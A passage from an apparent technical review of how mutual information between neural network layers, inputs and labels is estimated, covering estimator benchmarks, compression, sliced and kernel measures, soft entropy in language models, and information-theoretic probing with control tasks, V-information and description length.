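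With 512 candidates, InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed ln 512, or 6.24 nats. KSG has a worse problem, because its estimate falls from 8.14 to 4.95 nats while the true value quadruples. If the four cases were layers of a network, KSG's estimates would suggest that the last layer lost information. In high dimensions, WKL came closer to the true value on average, but its estimates varied by tens of nats between runs.

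MINDE-C is clearly the best in this table, but it needs many samples. With four dimensions and a true value of 8 nats, the estimates were:

| Samples | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.35 | 5.09 | 6.22 | 360.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.16 | 5.80 | 6.71 | 28.90 |
| 10,000 | 6.55 | 5.94 | 6.76 | 8.12 |
| 100,000 | 7.38 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.81 |

The overestimate at 100 samples probably comes from memorisation. Each value of one variable appears in the sample with only one value of the other, so a network that memorises the sample behaves as though the first variable determined the second. More data doesn't correct InfoNCE or MINE, whose estimates hardly change between 1,000 and 100,000 samples.

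With 10,000 samples of one-dimensional variables, the average error across distributions was about 1.1 nats for InfoNCE, 1.4 to 1.5 for MINE and 1.5 to 1.7 for NWJ. Making the critic eight times wider barely changed the error, which depends far more on the true mutual information. In a test on Gaussian variables, InfoNCE was off by 0.03 nats when the true value was 2 nats and by 3.9 when it was 10.

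Foresti and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour methods for low-dimensional data, where they need the least computation and are the most accurate overall. They are not the most accurate on every distribution, though. On the same Gaussian test, KSG's error at 5 nats was 0.83, compared with 0.30 for InfoNCE. On a skewed distribution with a heavy tail, KSG did better, with an error of 0.11 compared with 0.37 for InfoNCE.

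The tests on images are closer to what a researcher faces with a network. On raw MNIST pixels, both nearest-neighbour methods and InfoNCE failed to finish within the time limit. For pairs of images that shared 2.3 nats of information through their digit, MINE was off by 0.40 and MINDE-C by 0.51. When the images shared 5 nats through their brightness, MINE's error rose to 2.30 and MINDE-C's to 0.93.

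They also estimated mutual information between pairs of CIFAR-10 images (photographs in ten classes) from the activations of a trained classifier. With 16 activations per image, KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats. With 512, KSG ran out of time and MINDE was numerically unstable, but the critics were accurate to within 0.05 nats. The critics' result is encouraging for measuring small amounts of shared information between wide layers. However, they failed completely on the uncompressed images, so their success depended on the network having already simplified the data.

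Foresti and colleagues took the 64-dimensional Gaussian variables and applied an increasing function to each coordinate to make it uniform. This change is invertible, so the mutual information was still 128 nats, but MINDE-C's estimate fell from about 100 to 50. Two layers that hold the same information could therefore get very different estimates just because their activations have differently shaped distributions.

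### The cost of a layer-by-layer analysis

Training a critic or diffusion model produces an estimate for one pair of variables. Activations differ between layers and between checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), so the researcher usually has to retrain the estimator for each layer and checkpoint.

Consider a model with 32 layers and 20 checkpoints. Drawing an information plane takes two values for each layer at each checkpoint:

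32 × 20 × 2 = 1,280 estimates

Measuring the information shared between every pair of layers takes many more, since 32 layers form 496 pairs:

496 × 20 = 9,920 estimates

Foresti and colleagues averaged ten runs with different random seeds in their synthetic tests. Doing the same here would take 12,800 runs for the information plane and 99,200 for the pairs.

Foresti and colleagues report the size of the MINDE training runs but not how long they took. They trained a network of 11,000 parameters for 10,000 steps on the small synthetic tests, and one of 14.4 million parameters for 500,000 steps on the MNIST images. With the MNIST settings, one run for each of the 1,280 estimates would take 640 million training steps. Assuming a run takes ten minutes on one processor, the information plane would take about 9 days without repeats and the layer pairs about 69 days. With ten seeds, the pairs would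 take nearly two years, although the runs are independent and can be spread over many machines.

Some methods train several networks for each estimate. In *NMINE*, Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026) estimate mutual information as a fraction of the entropy of one variable, to make values easier to compare across datasets. They train three critic networks for every pair of variables, one for 500 epochs and two for 100 epochs each. The information plane would require up to 3,840 critics. Their estimate of mutual information is not a bound. They tested the method on Gaussian variables of at most eight dimensions.

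Storage is less of a problem. If each layer has 4,096 activations, saving them for 10,000 inputs at all 20 checkpoints takes about 105 gigabytes in single precision. But 4,096 dimensions is eight times as many as in the widest set of activations in the benchmark, and 10,000 inputs may be too few for a generative estimator.

KSG needs no training, and an estimate from 10,000 samples requires only about 50 million distances. This makes it practical for single neurons or small groups of neurons, where it is also fairly accurate, but it would probably underestimate mutual information badly on whole layers. For I(T;Y) with few labels, a classifier gives a lower bound using a fraction of the compute a diffusion model needs. For I(X;T), no method in the benchmark was accurate at the size of a real layer without using a lot of compute.

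These counts assume that good values for the learning rate, critic size and batch size are already known. Trying five combinations turns 1,280 runs into 6,400. Because the true mutual information is unknown, a researcher can't check directly which combination gives the most accurate estimate, but can build artificial variables with the same dimensions as the layer and a known mutual information, as Foresti and colleagues did, and see which settings recover it. This takes more training, and mutual information may be easier to estimate for the artificial variables than for the activations.

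## Estimates that first simplify the representation

No estimator works well on thousands of activations, so several groups measure the mutual information of a smaller representation computed from the layer. By the data processing inequality, this representation can't carry more information than the original, so its exact mutual information is a lower bound on the layer's. The two are equal only if the discarded part adds no information, and every method here depends on an assumption about what can safely be discarded.

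### Compressing before estimating

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev et al., 2023) relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface with few dimensions. For example, photographs of one object from many angles each contain thousands of pixels, but the camera's position and orientation determine them all. An encoder that gives every point on the surface its own code preserves the mutual information, because the encoding is invertible.

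One method compresses images with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it, and compresses a layer's activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which they vary most. It then applies WKL, one of the nearest-neighbour methods in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, to the compressed values. As always, the network must be noisy, so the method adds Gaussian dropout.

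In tests on 5,000 pairs of synthetic images with known mutual information, compression made the estimates much more accurate. On 8 × 8 images, the mean squared error of WKL was 75 without compression and 1.7 after PCA, which is still a typical error of about 1.3 nats.

Butakov and colleagues then drew information planes for a five-layer MNIST classifier, reducing both the images and each layer to four numbers. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. The information rose and fell several times, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss. They cite an estimate that MNIST images vary along 12 or 13 dimensions, so four numbers probably miss some of the variation. A phase in the plot could therefore come from a change in what the four numbers capture.

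### When the label depends on a small direction

Suppose a layer has two independent Gaussian activations, T₁ with a standard deviation of 1 and T₂ with a standard deviation of 0.01. The label is the sign of T₂, so the layer carries 1 bit of information about the label.

PCA with one component keeps T₁, which accounts for 99.99% of the variance. But T₁ is independent of the label, so the estimate drops to zero. The true mutual information is still 1 bit, and the next layer could use it by multiplying T₂ by 100. A researcher who checked the reconstruction error would not notice the loss, because the error is only 0.01% of the variance.

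Butakov and colleagues proved that, for any amount of information, there are variables for which the linear compression with the smallest squared error loses all of it. Scaling every neuron to the same variance would fix the example above, but not a version in which one neuron computes T₁ + T₂ and the other T₁ − T₂. Those neurons already have equal variances, and PCA still keeps only T₁.

Noise limits the damage. If a layer of n neurons has independent Gaussian noise of variance s² in each, and PCA keeps n′ components, the loss is at most

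((n − n′)/2) ln(1 + λ/s²) nats

where λ is the largest variance, before noise, among the discarded directions. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 brings this down to 0.005 nats, but only because the noise already hides T₂. With a standard deviation of 0.001 the limit is 2.3 nats, more than the whole label, so it guarantees nothing. It also adds up over directions. If PCA reduces 4,096 neurons to four components, and the variance in each discarded direction is just 1% of the noise variance, the limit is 20 nats.

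### Compressing both variables together

PCA discarded T₂ because it does not use the label. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training the two encoders together. Each variable gets a code of eight numbers, and four decoders are trained to reconstruct each variable from its own code and from the other variable's code. In the example, T₁ does not help predict the label, so training to reconstruct the label from the representation's code favors keeping T₂.

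Compressing Y into a code Z_Y loses this much information:

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z_Y) = h(X|Z_Y) − h(X|Y)

The last term doesn't depend on the encoder, so the best code is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about X. Gowri and colleagues can't minimise that uncertainty directly, so they minimise the squared error of predicting X from the code, which gives an upper bound on that uncertainty. They train on half the samples and run KSG on the codes of the other half, so that overfitting doesn't create false dependence. They call the result latent mutual information.

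With 2,000 samples of Gaussian variables, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely above 100 dimensions. Latent mutual information stayed stable up to 5,000 dimensions when only a few of them were dependent, and it was the most accurate method in 83% of the settings. For one correlated pair of dimensions carrying 1 bit, it needed at most 4,000 samples to get within 0.1 bits of the true value. KSG did not reach that accuracy with 10,000 samples once the variables had 13 dimensions.

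It also came close to the true value on MNIST images of zeros and ones, and on 1,024-dimensional activations from a protein language model, where the shared information was between 0 and 1 bit. This is encouraging for estimating I(T;Y), because labels are low-dimensional.

The method did worse as more dimensions became dependent, and it had no advantage when all of them were. This is a problem for estimating I(X;T), because an early layer may preserve most of an image's details. Predicting one variable from the other with squared error also captures only dependence that affects the average. In the earlier coin-flip example, where T is either X or −X, the best prediction of T from X is always zero, so cross-prediction doesn't train the encoders to keep either variable. They would keep a variable only if doing so reduced the error in reconstructing it.

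### A protocol with checks and error bars

Abdelaleem and colleagues criticise latent mutual information for compressing the two variables independently, although the cross-prediction loss ties the encoders together. Their own protocol has no separate compression step. A critic maps each variable to a vector of k numbers and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors, so learning to recognise true pairs also means learning what to keep. The protocol then works as follows:

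1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate comes close to its ceiling, switch to a method such as SMILE.
2. During training, track the estimate on held-out data. Choose the epoch where it peaks, and report the estimate on the training data at that epoch.
3. Split the data into 1, 2, 3 and up to 10 equal subsets, and estimate the mutual information in each.
4. Increase k until the estimates stop rising.
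5. Plot the estimates against the number of subsets. If they lie on a line, extend it to zero subsets, which stands for infinite data, and report that value with a prediction interval. If they don't, report that the estimation failed.

Step 5 corrects the bias from small samples, and the spread between subsets supplies the error bars. Neither is standard for neural estimators.

In one test, a random network turned 10 hidden variables into 500-dimensional data with 4 bits of shared information. The protocol recovered almost exactly 4 bits from only 256 samples. For pairs of distorted MNIST images that shared only their digit, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits.

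Abdelaleem and colleagues also made the critic's vectors random and added a penalty for departures from a standard Gaussian, which limits how precisely the critic can memorise individual samples. When the true mutual information was 8 bits, ordinary SMILE overestimated it badly as the sample grew, while this version stayed accurate.

Accuracy again depended on low-dimensional structure. With the same 4 bits divided among 100 hidden variables, the critic recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 the estimate stayed far below the true value. The information is harder to detect when it is divided among more variables, since each of the 500 pairs carries only 0.008 bits.

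The checks detect instability, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. InfoNCE at its ceiling barely changes with the sample size, which is why the protocol needs its first step. Preprocessing the data with a fixed network may also make an estimate stable but wrong. On noisy CIFAR-100 images, estimates based on a pretrained image classifier quickly levelled off well below the theoretical maximum of 6.6 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the gap to similarities between classes, and a critic trained from scratch approached the same value. But estimates would also level off if the classifier had discarded some of the information.

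### Averaging over random projections

*Sliced Mutual Information* (2021) avoids learning a compression at all. Pick a random direction θ for X and another, φ, for Y, project each variable onto its direction, and measure the mutual information between the two resulting numbers. Sliced mutual information is the average over all pairs of directions:

SI(X;Y) = E[ I(θ·X; φ·Y) ]

Each term involves only two numbers, so nearest-neighbour methods estimate it well even when X and Y have thousands of dimensions. The average is zero if and only if X and Y are independent, and it satisfies a version of the chain rule. Rotating either variable doesn't change the average.

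However, it is a different quantity from mutual information. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, calculated it exactly for d independent pairs of Gaussian variables, each with correlation ρ. These are the values for ρ = 0.9, with the limit that sliced mutual information approaches as the correlation goes to 1:

| Dimensions | Mutual information (nats) | Sliced mutual information (nats) | Limit of the sliced value (nats) |
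|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 83.0 | 0.0041 | 0.0051 |

Sliced mutual information shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, even though each added dimension brings more shared information. In 100 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the projections onto them share almost no information. Sliced values therefore can't be compared between layers of different widths. Semenenko and colleagues found the same decline in simulations with non-Gaussian variables.

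Sliced mutual information also violates the data processing inequality. In the 10-dimensional case, replacing nine coordinates of each variable with copies of the tenth lowers the true information from 8.30 to 0.83 nats but raises the sliced value from 0.046 to 0.83. A layer that discarded nine tenths of its information could therefore appear to have gained a great deal of it. When Semenenko and colleagues trained a network to maximise sliced mutual information, its representations collapsed into this kind of redundancy.

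*k-Sliced Mutual Information* (2022) projects onto k dimensions instead of one, which preserves more of each variable, but the value still goes to zero as d grows. Another variant searches for the best projections instead of averaging. For Gaussian variables, its value depends only on the k strongest correlations.

In the earlier example, where the label is in T₂, a random projection of the layer almost always consists mainly of T₁. Slicing therefore reduces the 1 bit of information to less than 0.01 bits, which is nonzero but easy to miss.

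### Kernel measures in place of Shannon information

Two other measures compare inputs with each other using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The kernel is usually exp(−‖t − t′‖²/2w²), where the researcher chooses the width w. For N inputs, the kernel gives an N × N table of similarities, whatever the number of neurons.

Matrix-based Rényi entropy divides the table by N, which makes its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and then treats them as probabilities:

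S_α = [1/(1 − α)] log₂ Σ λᵢ^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's formula applied to the eigenvalues. To get a joint entropy for X and T, we multiply their tables entry by entry and rescale the result. The substitute for mutual information is S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T). It requires no training and no model of the distribution, and it is finite even for a deterministic layer because none of these entropies can exceed log₂ N.

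The estimate depends heavily on the kernel width w. With a very narrow kernel, each of 1,000 distinct inputs resembles only itself, so every eigenvalue is 1/1,000. All three entropies are then about 10 bits, and so is the estimated mutual information, even if the variables are independent. With a very wide kernel, all inputs look alike and the estimate is zero. Choosing w is much the same problem as choosing a bin width.

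The measure can be negative. For ten samples of two binary variables, with six pairs (0,0), two pairs (0,1) and two pairs (1,0), it gives −0.07 bits when the kernel is narrow and α = 2. It may also violate the data processing inequality, and its value changes when a layer's activations are stretched.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, asks whether inputs that are similar according to X are also similar according to T. If K and L are the two tables, and H is the matrix that subtracts the average from each row or column, then

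HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

With Gaussian kernels, the exact value of HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent. Its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in any number of dimensions, so it works well as a test of whether two variables are related. But it isn't measured in bits, it depends on w, and it doesn't necessarily fall as information passes through layers. If w = 1 in the example above, changing T₂ by 0.01 hardly affects any similarity, so the HSIC between the layer and its label is close to zero.

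Either measure can be useful for comparing representations. But Butakov and colleagues consider definitions of entropy other than Shannon's unsuitable for testing the claim that networks compress, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made that claim about Shannon's mutual information.

### Soft entropy in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, made the most ambitious attempt so far to draw information planes for large language models. They used an estimator called soft entropy, which Conklin had introduced in the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). For each layer, it works as follows:

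1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, which places it on a sphere.
2. Choose 100 random points wᵢ on the sphere.
3. Assign each vector t to all of the points at once, with more weight on the nearer ones: pᵢ(t) = exp(cos(t,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(t,wⱼ)/ε).
4. Average these weights over all tokens (the words or word fragments that the model reads), and compute the entropy of the resulting 100 numbers.
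5. Do the same for the tokens that share a label, and subtract the average entropy within labels from the total.

They divide the result by log 100 and average it over layers. They adjust the constant ε, which sets how sharply the weights concentrate, to the width of the model. The method needs only one pass through the text and no training, so 10,000 text samples took 10 to 70 minutes per model on two to eight processors.

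The labels stand in for the input and the output. A language model's full input is all the preceding text, which almost never repeats, so Conklin and colleagues use the current token as the input label, alone or with up to three tokens before it. The output label is an equally long stretch of the text that follows. They call the ratio of output information to input information the model's optimality. A ratio of 1 would mean everything the model keeps about the input is useful for prediction.

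They followed the OLMo2 models, which have 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, through pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the two larger models, both kinds of information rose at first. Then, as the loss levelled off, input information slowly fell and the ratio moved towards 1. In the smallest model, both kinds also rose at first, but the ratio then oscillated and drifted away from 1. In Pythia 6.9B, a model from another family, both were still rising late in training, which they attribute to too little training data. They also measured 75 finished open-weight models and found that most ended near the same point.

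### Soft bins and the objections to binning

Conklin and colleagues describe the method as a relaxed form of binning, and it avoids some of binning's problems. It uses 100 overlapping regions regardless of the layer's width, so its estimates don't get stuck at their maximum in wide layers the way binned estimates do. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the estimate, so growth in the weights alone can't be mistaken for compression. Using 50 regions instead of 100 changed the values slightly, but the two phases still appeared.

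The soft assignment also has a valid interpretation, in which the weights are probabilities for picking a single point at random. The difference in step 5 is then the mutual information between the label and the chosen point, so apart from sampling error it is a lower bound on the information that layer carries about the label.

But a lower bound can fall even when no information has been lost. If a model adds the same long vector to every activation vector in a layer, the resulting vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Their weights become nearly identical, and the measured information drops close to zero, even though the next layer could subtract the added vector. The main objection to binned information planes therefore still applies, because a fall in the plotted value can reflect geometry alone and doesn't show that the model has lost information. Conklin and colleagues claim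 only to measure a quantity that allows comparisons on the same data, not the true entropy.

The method also ignores vector length, so if the vectors for two kinds of input differed only in length, the soft entropy estimate would show no information about the difference.

Rare labels can also distort the ratio. If every input label and every output label occurs only once in the sample, each label has just one activation vector. The average entropy within labels is then the same for inputs and outputs, and the ratio is exactly 1 for any model. Longer stretches of text are rarer, so this effect probably explains part of the finding that models look more optimal when the labels cover more context. Conklin and colleagues call their estimates for up to three tokens reliable because the values settle by 5,000 samples, but they warn that the four-token estimates are noisy.

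The ratio also isn't strictly limited to 1. By the data processing inequality, a layer can't contain more information about the following text than about the whole preceding text. This bound doesn't apply to the current token alone, because the layer also draws on earlier tokens. A layer that retained almost no information about the current token but predicted the next one well could have a ratio far above 1.

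The ratio's link to performance doesn't depend on what the ratio means. Across 47 models from six families, the single-token ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Input information alone correlated at −0.38, and output information alone had almost no correlation. Conklin and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.76, using a simpler measurement, the soft-entropy information about a label for whether people had preferred or rejected a response. This label has only two values, so rare labels can't distort the estimate. However, models from the same family share data and training methods, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations.

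## Information that is present but hard to extract

Even the exact mutual information between a representation and a property can mislead, because it doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. A code could give every sentence its own whole number, in no particular order. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this code would have the same mutual information with any property of a sentence as the representation from BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a vector depending on the rest of the sentence.

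Each number identifies one sentence, so anyone with a complete list could look up the sentence and work out its tense, topic or sentiment. If half of all sentences are in the past tense, the number carries 1 bit of information about tense. But extracting that bit takes a table with an entry for every sentence. Someone who memorised the tense of the first million sentences would still have to guess for the next one. A simple classifier can predict tense much better from BERT's vectors, because sentences with similar grammar tend to get similar vectors.

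### Probing as estimation of mutual information

Many researchers keep their probes simple because a powerful probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. With X for the sentence, T for its representation and Y for the property, the argument goes:

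1. The aim of probing is to find out how much information a representation has about a property, which is I(T;Y).
2. I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), and H(Y) is the same for every representation, so the task is to estimate H(Y|T).
3. A probe assigns a probability to each label. Its average loss equals H(Y|T) plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the probe's. The divergence can't be negative, so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(T;Y).
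4. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so one should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is.
5. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one can recover the sentence from its representation.
6. By the data processing inequality, T then has exactly as much information about Y as X does: I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

A perfect probe would therefore give the same value for BERT's representation of a sentence as for the sentence itself. It would measure a fact about language, such as how much a sentence reveals about the grammar of its words, and nothing about BERT.

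Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet when the team estimated the information about parts of speech in eleven languages, BERT had the higher estimate in only five. In Turkish, its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's, although the team had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT's true value can't be lower, so its probes must have missed more of the information than fastText's did. The estimates were therefore affected by how hard the information was to extract, even though the experiment was designed to measure mutual information alone.

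One can question step 5, which assumes that activations have unlimited precision. Even a little noise would make some sentences impossible to tell apart. But the main dispute is about step 1. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the sentence has as much information as its representation, and conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. They note that an encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but that decryption still helps the reader. Similarly, BERT may help by making a property easier to predict.

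Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough neurons.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

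They tested several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons is far better at memorising. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that the representation makes grammar easy to extract. Dropout, a common way to regularise probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

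Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well partly because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task, which gives each word a random tag, is a lookup table. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Because the random tag depends only on the word, vectors that identify the word carry all the information about its tag, just as they do about its spelling.

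*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example of this problem. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode the answers to a control task.

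Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The objections support the narrower reading that the property is easier to learn from the representation than arbitrary labels are.

A control task is most convincing when it tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone cannot explain the results. The average difference was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B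 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, include the limits of the predictor in the definition of information. One first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f gives probabilities for the labels, either after seeing T, written f[T], or without seeing anything, written f[∅]. Then

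H_V(Y|T) = inf E[−log₂ f[T](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here inf means the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-information is therefore how much seeing T reduces this lowest loss. The family must also let a predictor ignore T, so V-information can't be negative.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, V-information can't exceed mutual information, provided V can still match the overall frequencies of the labels. Unlike mutual information, V-information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, so a family of fast algorithms may predict such a function's output from its input but not the reverse.

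Suppose an activation T is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the label Y is 1 if T is −2 or 2 and 0 otherwise. T determines Y, and half of the labels are 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V be the family of linear logistic probes, which predict

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wT + b))

With w = 1 and b = 0, the probe does well at T = 2, but at T = −2 it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.12. Its average loss is 1.40 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting 50%.

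The best probe ignores T and predicts 50% for every point. The four points are symmetric around zero, so w and −w always give the same loss. The loss is also convex, so its value at w = 0, halfway between them, can't be higher than at either one. The lowest possible loss is therefore 1 bit, and the V-information is 0 bits.

Now give the probe T² as a second coordinate. T² is 4 when the label is 1 and 1 when the label is 0, so the probe can replace wT + b with a(T² − 2.5) and separate the labels. As a grows, the predictions become more confident:

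| Weight a | Average loss | Information extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 2 | 0.07 bits | 0.93 bits |
| 4 | 0.004 bits | 0.996 bits |

The probe cannot extract exactly 1 bit with any finite weight, but it can get as close as we like, so the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information has not changed, because anyone who knows T can calculate T².

The result depends on how V turns a score into probabilities. A linear rule that predicts 1 only when T is above 1.5 gets 75% of the labels right, although the linear logistic probe extracts 0 bits. If we learn how often each of the rule's two outputs is correct and use those frequencies as probabilities, we extract 0.31 bits. To interpret a value, we therefore need to know more about the family V than that it is linear.

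### Why processing can raise V-information

The data processing inequality holds for mutual information because anyone who has the original variable can do the processing. A predictor in V may not be able to. The linear logistic probe can't square T, so the extra coordinate T² gives it a feature it couldn't compute. If V already contained all quadratic probes, adding T² would change nothing. In general, processing can't raise V-information if V also contains every predictor formed by applying the processing step and then a predictor from V.

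Information about the label, when measured with linear probes, can rise from layer to layer even as mutual information stays constant or falls. This fits what people expect from a trained network, since a linear probe usually classifies photographs much better from a late layer than from the raw pixels.

In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) trained linear probes on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, to identify which of 76 words a recording contained. The estimated information was highest at a middle layer. When they trained all the later layers as part of the probe, the estimates rose throughout, so the middle layer had scored highest at least partly because a linear probe could read its information more easily.

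Choi and colleagues prefer to keep the usual definition of mutual information and treat the information a weak probe misses as estimation error. The numbers are the same under either definition, but their interpretation differs. In the example with four values, 0 bits is a very bad estimate of the mutual information but the correct V-information for linear logistic probes.

V-information is also easier to estimate. Suppose no predictor's log probability ever goes outside the range from −B to B. Xu and colleagues proved that with N samples and a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the error in nats is at most

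4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. For B = 5, δ = 0.01 and a million samples, the last term is only 0.03 nats. R usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger for more flexible families. The number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially with the mutual information, because the aim is only to find the best predictor in V. The guarantee assumes that training finds the predictor in V with the lowest loss on the sample, which is realistic for linear probes but not always for neural networks.

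### Counting the cost of learning

V-information describes the best predictor in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) account for the number of examples by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

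In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, where a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over the remaining labels

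If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, it predicts well early on and the code is short. Another version sends a compressed description of the probe's weights along with the labels, so simpler probes give shorter codes. The two versions gave similar results.

On ELMo's lowest layer, before any context enters, a standard probe was 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and 93.7% accurate on real ones. But the description length, measured with the online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, or about 0.32 and 0.18 bits for each of the 950,000 training words. The random tags were therefore harder to learn, despite the higher accuracy. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

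The total keeps growing as the dataset grows, so description lengths are comparable only for the same set of labels. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a particular dataset d_N of N examples:

I_θ(T→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | T, d_N)

Bayesian mutual information is a learner's average loss on new data without access to T, minus its average loss with access to T. The learner starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N examples. In this set-up, the value is zero before the learner has seen any data. With unlimited data and under suitable conditions, it approaches the true mutual information if the learner's family contains the true distribution, and otherwise the V-information of that family.

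Between those extremes it can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two English words, such as subject and verb. With very few examples, vectors from BERT and two related models made predictions worse than label frequencies alone did, while fastText's vectors already improved them. The probes had overfitted to the high-dimensional vectors. With more data, the newer models did better than fastText. The ranking of representations therefore depends on the amount of data, which a single score for each would not show. The experiments approximate the theory by training one best-fitting probe at each dataset size instead of averaging over all probes that fit.

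Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, deals with information that was already available before the layer. Subtracting a baseline's score from the layer's score can be unfair. For example, a layer might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", and a baseline of plain word vectors would score higher because most words aren't ambiguous. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe the baseline B and the representation together, and compare the result with a probe that sees only B:

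I_V(T→Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, T)

Unlike simple subtraction, conditional probing does not penalize a layer for failing to repeat what the baseline B already provides. One experiment used linear probes on ELMo's two contextual layers, with its lowest layer as the baseline. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. Much of the apparent decline arose because information available from the word alone was harder to extract from the second layer.

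Conditional probing changes the probe's input rather than its scoring, so it can be combined with description length. Description length and Bayesian mutual information are more useful for studying how quickly a property can be learned. V-information is simpler to interpret when data are plentiful and there is a reason for the choice of probe family.

### Recovering a layer's input

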